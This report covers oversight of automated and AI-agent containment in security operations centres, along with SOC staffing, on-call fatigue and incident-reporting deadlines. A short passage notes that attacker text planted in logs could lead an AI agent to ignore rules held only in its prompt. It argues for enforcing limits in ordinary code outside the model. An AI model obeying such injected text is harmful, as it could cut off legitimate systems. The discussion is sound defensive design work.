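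A pre-authorised action needs written terms that state what evidence triggers it, which machines it covers, which manager signed it and when it lapses. It also needs a limit on how many machines it can affect. If wrongly isolating one laptop costs $20,000, a faulty detection rule that isolates 20 can cost $400,000 within minutes. A cap of ten laptops an hour would prevent that, but it could also halt the defence during a real attack, because ransomware hits many machines at once. As a compromise, the software could page two people when it reaches the cap and meanwhile isolate only machines that show a second, independent sign of attack.

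### Keeping the limits outside the AI model

An instruction such as "never isolate the payment server" is a weak safeguard if it exists only in an AI agent's prompt. The model may misapply it, and an attacker who can get text into a log may be able to get the model to ignore it. A stronger design puts ordinary code between the model and the network to enforce the rule.

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, call this code a typed boundary, because it accepts only reports whose fields have the right names and data types. Each agent comes with a manifest, a file that lists the actions it may request. A case then proceeds as follows:

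1. A sensor raises an alert, and the software picks the agent for that type of attack.
2. The agent searches the logs, up to a fixed number of queries. It can read them but cannot change anything.
3. The agent ends with a report that names a target and confirms or rejects the suspected attack.
4. Ordinary code checks that the report has the required fields and that the manifest lists the requested action. If either check fails, the code refuses the request and records why.
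5. A separate program blocks the connection.

Another check would confirm that the target appears in the logs the agent read. The current software makes this comparison only after the run, too late to stop a deceived model from blocking the wrong address.

Barbieri and colleagues ran 18 trials of one ransomware-style attack on a small emulated network. In 13 of them, the agent blocked the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after starting work, and the attacker got no further than the first machine. In one of these 13 trials, harmless monitoring traffic went to the same address as the attacker's traffic, and the agent blocked only the port the attacker was using.

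In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. In one of these trials, the agent reported that it could not confirm an attack. In the remaining four, the boundary refused to act because the agent had not ended with a valid report, though one of these agents had produced eight reports along the way. Refusing was the safe response to a malformed request, but it left the attacker free to continue. The system should therefore page someone as soon as the boundary refuses, rather than only log the refusal.

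The choice of model made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six trials, while the older GPT-4o mini did so in two of six. Every trial included an attack, so the false alarm rate on ordinary working days was not measured.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) sorts the software's actions into three tiers. In the first, the software may read logs and query other tools without approval. In the second, it may take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second AI agent has checked the evidence. In the third, a person must click an approval button before the software acts. This tier includes disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of the network. The software must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes.

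The second tier is the weak point because its gatekeeper is also a language model and could be wrong about the same evidence. The paper is also inconsistent about this tier. It requires human sign-off for any configuration change in one place and lets the software contain threats alone in another, so a SOC that copied the design would have to choose between the two rules. It might want to assign the tier by machine as well as by action, because disconnecting a receptionist's laptop is much easier to reverse than disconnecting a database.

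Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested their system on recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory and on artificial traffic. They report a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that includes human approval, but they stop timing when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. If the analyst took five minutes to approve it, the cycle would last nearly 50 times as long.

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels of autonomy. At level 0 people do everything, and at level 1 the AI recommends. At level 2 it prepares actions and waits for approval on critical ones. At level 3 it carries out defined tasks alone and calls on people for exceptions, and at level 4 people mostly audit it. The framework calculates how much autonomy a task should get:

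$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

$C$ is the task's complexity, $R$ its risk and $T$ the analysts' trust in the AI, each from 0 to 1, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. For a moderately complex task with the highest possible risk ($C = 0.5$, $R = 1$), weights of 0.5 and trust of 0.9, the result is 0.925, which is level 4. The formula multiplies risk by distrust, so enough trust cancels any risk, and a well-trusted system could shut down the payment server by itself. A fixed maximum level for each action, regardless of trust, would prevent this.

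Mohsin and colleagues tested the framework in wargames on a simulated port, with an AI assistant that worked mostly at level 2. They report that the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and that analysts sometimes had to reverse the assistant's mistaken blocks. None of the reported tests used any of these three designs to control containment on a working organisation's network. The designs are useful as designs, but their error rates in live use are unknown.

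### Choosing a timeout default

If the software has paged everyone on the list and nobody has answered, it can keep waiting, contain the threat until someone lifts the containment, or contain the threat for a fixed period.

| Default | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | The attacker carries on | Nothing happens |
| Contain and notify | The attacker stays shut out | The disruption lasts until someone responds |
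| Contain for one hour | The attacker is shut out for an hour | The disruption lasts at most an hour |

The choice between waiting and containing depends on the probability $p$ that the attack is real, the harm $H$ that the attacker would do while the software waits, and the cost $C$ of containing something harmless. The software should contain if

$$pH > (1 - p)C$$

Suppose an alert has a 30 per cent chance of being real, and waiting would cause $500,000 of harm if it is. The expected harm from waiting is $150,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $20,000, the expected cost of isolating it is 0.7 × $20,000, or $14,000, so the software should isolate it. If wrongly isolating a payment system costs $400,000, the expected cost is $280,000, so the software should leave it running and keep trying to reach someone.

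The rule can also be written as a threshold, $p > C/(C+H)$, the same form Chowdhury and Tanvir use for triage. The software should isolate the laptop if the chance of an attack is above about 4 per cent, and the payment system if it is above about 44 per cent.

$H$ covers only the harm done before a person would step in, so it changes with the time of day. At noon, when an analyst answers in two minutes, $H$ may be small enough to justify waiting before isolating even a laptop. At 3 a.m., after three unanswered pages, the attacker may have until morning. At a 30 per cent chance of attack, isolating the payment system is worthwhile once $H$ exceeds about $933,000. The software should therefore re-evaluate its default each time a page goes unanswered.

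A mistake also costs more the longer it lasts, which is the main argument for automatic expiry. Suppose the $400,000 comes from losing $50,000 an hour in payments over an eight-hour night. Isolating the payment system for one hour then has an expected cost of only $35,000. If someone takes over the case within that hour, the isolation prevents the expected $150,000 of harm. If nobody does, the isolation ends and the attacker resumes. Temporary isolation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of someone responding in time is at least 23 per cent.

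Letting the isolation expire after an hour doesn't help if most of the damage happens at the start, for instance if cutting off a database corrupts it. A patient attacker can also wait until the isolation ends. The software should page people again well before the hour is up, and extend the isolation if it finds new signs of an attack.

### When the estimates are wrong

Bad estimates matter more for some machines than for others. If the true chance of an attack is 10 per cent instead of 30, isolating the laptop is still right. The payment system is much closer to its threshold, so an estimate of 50 per cent when the true chance is 30 would lead the software to isolate it, at an average loss of $130,000 each time.

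The estimate can be much further off when it comes from a benchmark. Nearly all of AIDA's escalations were real in its benchmark, but fewer than 1 per cent would be real in the live queue described earlier, so even the laptop should stay connected there. Isolating a laptop for each of the roughly 120 false escalations a day would cost $2.4 million, to prevent about $500,000 of harm.

The rule assumes that containment prevents harm, but an attacker may want the containment itself. Someone who learns which pattern makes the software isolate the payment system can produce that pattern to take the service offline. Past alerts give little warning of this, because the pattern may have been a reliable sign of intrusion until somebody started faking it. Other attackers will keep their activity just below the threshold.

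A SOC can make such tricks harder by requiring evidence from two sources, such as the login service and the server's own EDR program, when one intruder is unlikely to control both. It can also allow only one automatic containment of a critical system before a person has to review it. A second alarm on the same system within a week would then go to a person, who might notice that both alarms followed the same script.

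### Automatic containment in Microsoft's product

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption feature contains threats without asking anyone. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident, works out what the attacker controls, and contains it. It can disable an account, or stop other computers from communicating with a suspicious one. A newer option, still in preview, isolates a compromised computer for a limited time.

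Microsoft says it keeps the precision of containment at 99 per cent or higher, measured on production data. At that precision, the rule above would favour isolating even the payment system, since the expected cost of wrongly isolating it would be $4,000, against $495,000 of expected harm from waiting. But the 99 per cent figure comes from the vendor and is an average over many customers. A company whose administrators routinely use the same remote-control tools as intruders could have a much higher error rate on its most important accounts.

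Partial containment reduces the disruption a mistake can cause. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) reports that on critical machines, such as the domain controllers that check logins on a Windows network, Microsoft's software restricts only the network functions an attacker is using. The rest of the machine's work continues. This may let an organisation automate containment for systems that are too important to cut off completely.

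Customers can exempt user accounts, internet addresses and groups of devices from automatic containment. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, only security administrators and above can do this, and Microsoft discourages it. Containing an exempt asset has to wait for a person, so each exemption needs someone who can respond at night.

Several device group settings labeled "semi" require approval before the software cleans up certain files. Microsoft explains that attack disruption can still isolate devices in these groups without approval, and that only the setting "no automated response" exempts a group from attack disruption. That setting also switches off automated investigation for the whole group. A SOC should check an exclusion on a test machine before relying on it.

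An analyst can reverse an automatic action in a few clicks. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes the steps: the analyst opens the incident, selects the contained item and chooses "release from containment" for a device or "enable user" for an account. The analyst can also do this from a central list of automatic and manual actions. Deciding whether release is safe is more difficult, and the analyst should record the evidence for that decision before reversing the action.

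Another program can also reverse the action by accident. Microsoft warns that some companies run a script to make sure every current employee has a working account. During an attack, that script could re-enable an account the software had just disabled. The confirmation stage should therefore include a second check, some minutes later, that the account is still disabled.

### Stopping a pipeline without asking the chief executive

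Some decisions are too serious to leave to software but too urgent to send up to senior management. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southern and eastern United States, faced one on 7 May 2021. According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), by the company's chief executive, an employee found a ransom note on the office network just before 5 a.m. and told the operations supervisor in the control centre. The supervisor ordered the whole pipeline shut down. Staff began at about 5.55 and finished by 6.10.

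The supervisor feared that the ransomware would spread to the computers that control the pipeline. The person on shift had the authority to stop work, so nobody had to find an executive before dawn. Even so, about 70 minutes passed between the ransom note and the completed shutdown, most of them before staff started closing anything. This suggests that a supervisor with full authority still needs time to understand the case.

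Stopping the pipeline took 15 minutes, but the shutdown lasted six days and led to panic buying and empty petrol stations. Stopping it was therefore one of the least reversible actions a shift supervisor could take, although the valves could in principle have reopened the same morning. Blount, the chief executive, called it "absolutely the right decision" in remarks quoted by KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack*, and stood by employees' choice "to do what they were trained to do". He had reasons to say so because he was defending the company before Congress, and nobody can know whether the attackers would have reached the control systems.

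Letting shift supervisors stop a system works best where delay could injure people or wreck equipment. It is harder to justify for a shop's payment system, where either stopping or waiting would mostly lose money and an on-call commander could decide within ten minutes. In either case, the organisation should write down in advance who can restart the system, because a supervisor who stops a pipeline at 6 a.m. is poorly placed to judge a few hours later whether every infected computer is clean.

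### Who answers for a mistake

Blount's public support matters because people hesitate to use authority when they may lose their jobs for it. If managers blame analysts for a needless shutdown but treat a slow response as bad luck, analysts will wait even when the written rules allow them to act.

ISC2 (2026), a professional association for cybersecurity workers, surveyed 856 of them who use AI in their jobs. It asked who answers for it when an action recommended by AI turns out to be wrong:

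| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| The human decision-makers | 50% |
| It varies with the severity | 21% |
| Responsibility is ambiguous | 10% |
| Nobody clearly owns the outcome | 8% |

Most of the others had not yet seen such an error. Among those who had, about one in five therefore worked somewhere with unclear or missing responsibility. The analyst who approved the action and the manager who bought the software and set its limits are both human decision-makers, and the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

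In the same survey, 24 per cent of respondents said their employers often or very often expect them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the software produced it. Another 40 per cent said this happens sometimes. Holding an analyst responsible under those conditions is unfair, and it probably does little for security, because an analyst who can't check a recommendation can only accept or refuse it blindly.

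A clearer arrangement assigns responsibility by decision. The manager who signed a pre-authorised action is responsible for what the system does within its terms, even when nobody is watching. The engineers who maintain the software are responsible for any action outside those terms. An analyst is responsible for approving or overriding a recommendation, judged on the evidence available at the time. The case file should name all of these people, so that nobody has to work out who was responsible after an outage.

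Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, so supervised automatic containment could comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

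Many security tools may never fall under Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supplies, but according to recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create rules, so the exemption is likely but not certain. A product that also rates employees' performance could still be high-risk for that reason.

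### A fault that looked like an attack

Cloudflare runs a network that protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites. One of its automated features, Bot Management, scores each visit for signs that it comes from a program instead of a person. On 18 November 2025 this feature brought down much of the network, and staff at first suspected an attack.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a change in database permissions at 11.05 UTC. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Bot Management needs. The new file exceeded the software's limit of 200 traits, so the software crashed and websites returned errors.

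This looked like an attack for three reasons. First, the network kept failing and recovering, which is rare for an internal error. This happened because the database produced a new file every five minutes and only some of its servers had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated. Second, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down, which turned out to be a coincidence. Third, Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks that flood a network with traffic.

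| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11.28 | Customers' sites start to return errors |
| 11.31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11.35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13.05 | Staff bypass the faulty software for two services, which reduces the damage |
| 13.37 | Staff are confident that the Bot Management file is the cause |
| 14.30 | A correct file is in place and most traffic flows again |
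| 17.06 | All services are back to normal |

Detection took three minutes, but diagnosis took more than two hours, over two-thirds of the time until most traffic recovered. A list of recent changes at the top of the incident record might have shortened the diagnosis, because the permissions change came only 23 minutes before the first errors. Adding such a list to a handoff record takes little effort, and it gives responders an innocent explanation to test alongside the hostile one.

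The fault also shows how an automated system can misjudge everyone at once. Sites on an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but the system gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites set to block bots then blocked large numbers of real people. No single block would have justified paging a person, so a limit on the total number of blocks would have been more useful than a check on each one.

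Cloudflare says that when its software receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good version. If there isn't one, the software either lets traffic through unchecked or stops it, depending on what engineers chose for that product. For Bot Management, they chose to let it through. This is a timeout default for a machine waiting for another machine, and it follows the same logic, since a few hours of unfiltered bots harm customers less than an outage.

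### Emergency access

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company's own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed during this outage and a shorter one on 5 December. Some internal tools depended on the services that had failed. Customers who weren't already signed in could not change their settings, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel used another Cloudflare product that was down.

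Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is a guarded way into systems when normal login fails. Cloudflare had it before the outage, but only a handful of people could use it, and it opened only some of the tools. By May 2026 the company had built backup authorisation for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. Each additional person with emergency access is someone else an attacker can trick or rob, but Cloudflare's experience suggests that a company can also give access to too few people, particularly if they might all be unavailable at once.

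Emergency credentials must not depend on any system that staff may need them to repair. It is sensible to have at least two emergency accounts outside the normal login service, each with a long random password and a physical security key. Each account's password and key should be locked in separate places, so that a single theft doesn't give access to the account. Analysts on call at home overnight can't open a safe at headquarters, so they need another way in, such as a personal key that works only after a second person approves it by phone. Printed instructions should be kept with the credentials, because a network failure can also cut off access to documents, as it did for the Irish health service.

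Every use of the emergency account should page at least two people, including someone who did not request the access. The log of the user's actions should go to a separate system that the account can't alter, since an intruder who stole the account would otherwise erase the evidence first. If that system is down too, a colleague on the call can write down each command and its time. The log should also include the reason for using the account, so that anyone reviewing it the next day can much more easily tell a legitimate repair from a theft.

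Access should end automatically after a few hours unless a second person agrees to extend it. Afterwards, someone other than the user should end all open sessions, change the password and check the log against the incident record. Ending the sessions is easy to forget, and Sophos' phishing case shows the harm a leftover session can do. The same steps apply when a holder leaves the company, even if they never used the account.

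Emergency accounts also need an exemption from automatic containment. A 3 a.m. login to an account that nobody has used for a year looks like an intrusion, and software that disabled the account would lock out the people repairing the network. Because the exemption leaves a powerful account without automatic protection, each login must trigger a page to someone who can phone the user and disable the account by hand if the user can't confirm the login.

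## Nights, weekends and staffing

Permissions and emergency accounts are little use if nobody answers the page, and attackers often strike when few people are at work. Sophos found that, in its latest cases, attackers deployed 88 per cent of ransomware and carried out 79 per cent of data theft outside business hours in the victim's local time.

### How much riskier the night is

These shares sound overwhelming, but most of the week falls outside business hours. A 40-hour working week leaves 128 of the 168 hours, or 76 per cent, so attackers who ignored the clock would still launch about three-quarters of their ransomware then. It is more useful to compare the number of attacks per hour:

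$$\frac{88.1 / 128}{11.9 / 40} \approx 2.3$$

Sophos counts 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday as business hours, which makes a 50-hour week. By that definition, ransomware is 3.1 times as likely in an hour outside business hours as in an hour inside them, and data theft is 1.6 times as likely. These estimates are better than the earlier calculation, which gives about 2.3 for ransomware, because they use the same hours as Sophos's count.

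Attacks most often begin around midnight. Sophos could establish the starting time of 321 attacks of various kinds since 2023, and 37 per cent of them began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. If attacks were spread evenly over the day, the figure would be 17 per cent. The fewest began between 6 a.m. and noon. Sophos thinks attackers prefer to avoid being noticed, though some may be working office hours in a distant time zone.

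Out-of-hours ransomware attacks were spread almost evenly across the days of the week, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays. If they were spread exactly evenly, an attack would be about 1.7 times as likely in an hour on a weekday evening or night as in an hour at the weekend. But an office that closes at 6 p.m. on Friday stays empty for 62 hours, compared with 14 on a weeknight, so an unanswered weekend attack can do more damage.

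Attackers usually deploy ransomware as the last step of an attack, and they may take the earlier steps by day. In about half of Sophos's cases, the intruder went unnoticed for at least three days, which would include some working hours unless there was a public holiday. A day shift that clears its queue can therefore prevent some of the night's emergencies.

### How many people one seat takes

Filling one seat all year takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours. An employer pays a full-time analyst for about 2,080 hours a year, but 25 days of leave, eight public holidays, five days of illness and five of training use up 344 of them. The analyst is at the desk for the other 1,736, so one seat needs

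$$\frac{8{,}760}{1{,}736} \approx 5 \text{ people}$$

Five people are just enough to staff the position. If one resigns, the other four fall short by about 35 hours a week until a replacement is ready.

A team needs ten people to make sure that nobody works alone. A lone analyst has no one to check a doubtful decision, and cannot handle an incident and watch for new alerts at the same time.

Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, reports that 79 per cent of SOCs operate around the clock, and that the most common answer to how many people a SOC needs was ten. Those ten also handle incident response, threat intelligence and engineering, and the most common size range, two to ten people, includes much smaller teams. Many SOCs that report round-the-clock cover must therefore rely at night on one person on shift, someone on call or an outside company. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey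 Insights*, lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions SOCs most often outsource, frequently just for the off-hours.

### How long an escalation waits

A second or third analyst shortens the wait by much more than their share of the work would suggest. The standard queue model, known as M/M/c, shows why. It assumes that cases arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, and that each of $c$ analysts finishes them at an average rate $\mu$. The mean wait before someone picks up a case is

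$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the chance that every analyst is busy when the case arrives. With $a = \lambda/\mu$, that chance is

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

Suppose six escalations arrive each hour and each takes 15 minutes, so $\lambda = 6$ and $\mu = 4$. This load is plausible because the roughly 120 false escalations a day estimated earlier for AIDA come to five an hour.

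| Analysts | Cases that have to wait | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 30 minutes | Mean wait if arrivals double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 19 minutes | 24% | They never catch up |
| 3 | 24% | 2.4 minutes | 1% | They never catch up |
| 4 | 7% | 27 seconds | Under 0.1% | 7.6 minutes |

With two analysts, nearly a quarter of cases wait longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time before anyone opens them, even though the analysts are busy only three-quarters of the time. If arrivals double to 12 an hour, the work fills all of three analysts' time, so they can never catch up after a busy spell and the queue keeps growing on average.

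On a quiet night when only two cases arrive each hour, a lone analyst is idle half the time, but the mean wait is still 15 minutes. A second analyst cuts the wait to one minute.

Real incidents are worse than the model predicts because their alerts arrive in bursts. The model treats cases as independent, but an intruder who reaches a server may set off alerts on ten machines within a minute. Three analysts can handle twelve cases an hour and usually receive six, so they need about 100 minutes to clear the extra ten. If two of them leave the queue to deal with the intruder, the third can handle only four cases an hour while six arrive.

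Grouping related alerts helps most here. If the software recognises that the ten alerts belong together, it can send them to one analyst as a single case. The SOC can also set a queue length at which the software pages an extra person, so an analyst handling an incident doesn't have to stop and ask for help.

### One analyst per shift at Capita

Capita, a large British outsourcing company, had too few people in its SOC for months before an attack in March 2023. According to the *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the attack began when an employee downloaded a malicious file. Within ten minutes, at 8 a.m. on a Wednesday, the EDR software raised a high-priority alert. Capita aimed to respond to 95 per cent of such alerts within an hour, but the SOC didn't isolate the laptop until Friday evening, 58 hours later.

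By then the attacker had long since gained control of an administrator account, which had taken about four and a half hours. They went on to steal the records of 6.6 million people and tried to deploy ransomware on more than 1,000 machines the following Friday.

Capita blamed its slow response on an unusually high number of alerts. High-priority alerts that March were running at twice their average for the previous six months. But the ICO found that the SOC had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30 per cent of high-priority alerts in every month since November, and that it did worse in December and January, when there were fewer of them. The SOC often had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considers three typical for a company of Capita's size.

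Capita objected that its one-hour target was an ambitious internal goal, and said its software had stopped the malicious program automatically. The ICO replied that the program had already run long enough to download the attacker's tools. It concluded that isolating the laptop within an hour, or even four, would probably have prevented the theft.

A night shift alone would not have saved Capita, because the alert arrived on a weekday morning. A SOC that can't keep up at 8 a.m. should add people to the day shift before it pays for a night shift. Capita's managers knew about the problem and had approved money for improvements in January, two months before the attack.

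### Four ways to cover the night

An organisation can staff a night shift, call analysts at home, pass the work to colleagues in another time zone, or pay another company to do the monitoring.

| Arrangement | First response | Local knowledge | Authority to act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed night shift | Minutes, if the queue is short | High | Whatever managers delegate | About five people per seat |
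| On-call staff at home | 5 to 30 minutes, plus time to wake up properly | High | Whatever managers delegate | A rota of about eight people, with extra pay |
| Teams in several time zones | Minutes | Good, if the previous team leaves clear notes | Needs permissions in every region | At least two full teams |
| Outside monitoring service | 15 minutes to 4 hours, by contract | Low | Only what the contract allows | A fee, plus someone in-house to take escalations |

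The times for outside services come from the ICO, which compared the published promises of 16 providers for high-priority alerts. The average promised time was 68 minutes, more than twice the average breakout time. A provider may count a case as "responded to" once an analyst has opened it, so a customer should ask how long containment takes. An outside analyst may not know that a particular server runs the payroll, and can't do much about an attack if the contract allows them only to send an email.

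The third most common set-up in Crowley's 2026 survey is "follow the sun", in which teams in several time zones each work during their own daytime. This spares analysts the harm that night shifts do to health. It doesn't solve the weekend problem, because Saturday in London is also Saturday in Singapore. It also adds a handoff for each case still open at the end of a shift.

For a team of about ten, combining an outside service with in-house analysts makes the most sense. The service can watch at night, with written permission to isolate laptops and sign users out, while one analyst stays on call for servers and anything the service doesn't recognise. This gives the company a fast response to common attacks and leaves the difficult ones to someone who knows its systems. The company must still test whether the service uses its permissions.

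### How much on-call work people can do

Google's *Being On-Call* describes the company's on-call limits for site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. These engineers mostly deal with faults rather than attacks, but the limits are a useful starting point for security teams because they are based on how much time and sleep people need.

Google's engineers spend at most a quarter of their time on call. Two are on call at once, each for a week at a time, so a team at a single site needs at least eight engineers, and a team split between two sites needs at least six at each. Most 12-hour shifts should have no incidents, and an engineer should get no more than two in a shift, because finding the cause of an incident, fixing it and writing it up takes six hours on average.

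The required response time determines what an engineer can do while on call. Google's *On-Call* explains that a five-minute response means keeping a charged, logged-in laptop within arm's reach, while a 30-minute response leaves time for a short errand. Google compensates engineers with time off or money, and caps the amount so that nobody takes on too many shifts for the pay.

An on-call rota of eight people is not much cheaper than two staffed seats, which need ten. The saving comes from the work on-call staff can still do by day if the night was quiet. According to an article from USENIX, a computing association, many services are too small to justify Google's minimum of eight engineers, so one team often ends up covering several very different services, which is a heavy mental load. A security analyst on call for laptops, cloud accounts and factory equipment has the same problem, with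 no colleague nearby to ask at 3 a.m.

The limit of two incidents rules out on-call cover for a busy queue. Five escalations an hour come to 60 in a 12-hour night. Even if each took only a few minutes, the person on call would be awake all night and then expected at work in the morning.

### Judgement just after waking

People make worse decisions in the first minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. The Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997) reports an experiment in which Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck used a fire alarm to wake 12 volunteers, aged 18 to 30, twice in one night, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep. The volunteers then played a computer game in three-minute rounds, sending a truck and a helicopter to put out forest fires. Pisani and Bruck subtracted from each score what would have survived without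 any help, and compared the result with the volunteers' scores when fully awake.

| Minutes after waking | Performance after deep sleep | Performance after REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 51% | 65% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 83% |
| 6–9 | 68% | 97% |
| 9–12 | 74% | 75% |
| 12–15 | 96% | About normal |

The study had only 12 people, so the individual figures are rough, and the late dip after REM sleep may be chance. The volunteers also knew an alarm was coming and had nothing at stake. A real emergency might wake people faster, but an analyst on a third broken night would probably do worse than a rested student.

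Other research suggests that the effect often lasts longer. *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* gives a typical range of 15 to 30 minutes. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) cites effects of up to two hours. The impairment is worst when people wake from deep sleep, are already short of sleep, or wake between about 3 and 5 a.m. Many pages will arrive then if attacks start around midnight.

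Sleep inertia doesn't seem to make every kind of mistake more likely. In *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022) tested 104 people for anchoring, the tendency to guess close to a number they have just seen. Those who had just woken at night were no more prone to it than those tested by day. This is mildly reassuring for analysts who wake up to an AI's verdict, which may work a little like an anchor. But estimating a number is quite different from judging evidence of an attack, so relying on this result would be unwise.

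Kovac and colleagues suggest keeping one person awake for critical work, waiting 30 minutes after waking before starting anything that isn't urgent, and using checklists and a second person to catch errors. Some evidence supports caffeine before a planned nap and bright light on waking, but there is little for cold air or exercise. Hardly anyone has tested whether such measures reduce accidents at work.

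A SOC can rarely wait half an hour, unless the software has already contained the threat. An analyst who has just woken up should therefore be free to take easily reversible steps from a checklist at once. During the first 15 minutes or so, they should phone a colleague before doing anything that is hard to undo. The call takes a few minutes and lets the colleague check that the analyst is awake and understands the case.

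### Does AI triage remove the need for night staff?

AI triage can take over a great deal of reading. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the company TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would fill nearly 94 eight-hour analyst shifts if each alert got ten minutes. Allowing for days off, illness and training, the SOC would have to employ about 158 people. No ordinary company would hire that many, so without AI triage most alerts would realistically get much less attention or none.

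Whether anyone still has to stay awake at night depends largely on how many cases the AI escalates. At AIDA's false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent, a queue of 10,000 alerts a day produces about 60 false escalations in a 12-hour night. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours, more than one analyst can do in that time. To stay within Google's limit of two incidents a shift, the rate would have to fall to about 0.04 per cent. Newer models may reach that rate, but a SOC would have to measure it on its own alerts.

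At a small firm with 300 alerts a day, the same AI would produce about two false escalations a night, which one person on call could handle. So the claim that AI can replace a night shift is plausible for small organisations and much weaker for large ones, unless most of the escalated cases can wait until morning. Some can wait if the software has already isolated the affected laptop. But leaving all 60 of the large firm's cases until morning would keep three analysts busy for five hours, and a real attack might be near the end of the queue.

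Even a perfect triage system would leave work for a person. Somebody has to phone the employee whose account shows unusual activity, decide whether a hospital can do without a server for an hour, and notice when the AI itself stops working, perhaps because the attack has cut off its logs. The software can apply a timeout default, but only as a stopgap until that person arrives.

Few SOCs seem ready to rely on AI in this way. In Crowley's 2026 survey of 444 security workers, 79 per cent used AI tools, but only 36 per cent said AI was a defined part of their SOC's operations. Asking a chatbot about an alert during the day does not test whether it can run the night shift.

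### Do analysts lose skill?

If AI closes the routine cases, analysts get less practice. Google warns that engineers who are rarely on call can become overconfident or lose confidence, and that gaps in their knowledge show up only during an incident. It therefore wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, and has teams act out past incidents for practice. Google's advice and Crowley's warning about analysts who can't check what an AI tells them are both based on experience, not on measurements of analysts' skill before and after AI took over their routine work.

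An AI that removes harmless alerts could instead improve analysts' judgment, because a higher share of the alerts they see would be real attacks. In the alarm experiment described earlier, people who trained on a higher share of real attacks later judged alarms better. But analysts might see so little ordinary activity that they forget what it looks like, which would make it harder to recognize an unusual but harmless login when an alert wakes them up.

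The lack of real attacks may be a bigger problem than the lack of routine alerts. The supercomputing centre in Yang and colleagues' study had about one successful attack every 20 weeks. If eight people took turns as the main person on call, each would face one about every three years. In Crowley's 2025 survey, SOC staff most commonly stayed for three to five years, so many would leave after handling one or two. This problem existed before AI triage, so analysts need exercises with or without it.

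Losing entry-level work could do more lasting harm. Google's new engineers usually need three to nine months before they go on call, and analysts have traditionally learned the job by triaging routine alerts. A SOC that automates triage could have its junior analysts do the blind review of closed alerts, which would give them practice with ordinary cases.

### Reporting deadlines run through the weekend

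Night and weekend staff also have legal deadlines to meet. The EU's NIS2 directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Under Article 23, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification.

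If an analyst recognises a significant incident at 11.30 p.m. on a Friday, the early warning is due by 11.30 p.m. on Saturday and the fuller notification by the same time on Monday. A company whose lawyers work only Monday to Friday would miss the first deadline before any of them heard about the incident.

The early warning is short. Where applicable, it must indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The duty analyst could draft it from the handoff record, but someone authorised to send it must be on the weekend rota, with a backup. They also need the authority's contact details and a login that works when the organisation's network is down.

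The ICO treated Capita's slow response to the alert as a breach of data protection law in its own right. This suggests that a SOC would be unwise to leave alerts unread until Monday to delay the deadline, which starts when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

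## How demonstrations differ from live operation

Several of the staffing estimates above start from error rates measured on recorded or simulated attacks. A SOC that plans its night rota around such a rate assumes that the software will do about as well on the SOC's alerts and that staff will respond as planned. Little published evidence supports either assumption.

### How little of the research comes from working SOCs

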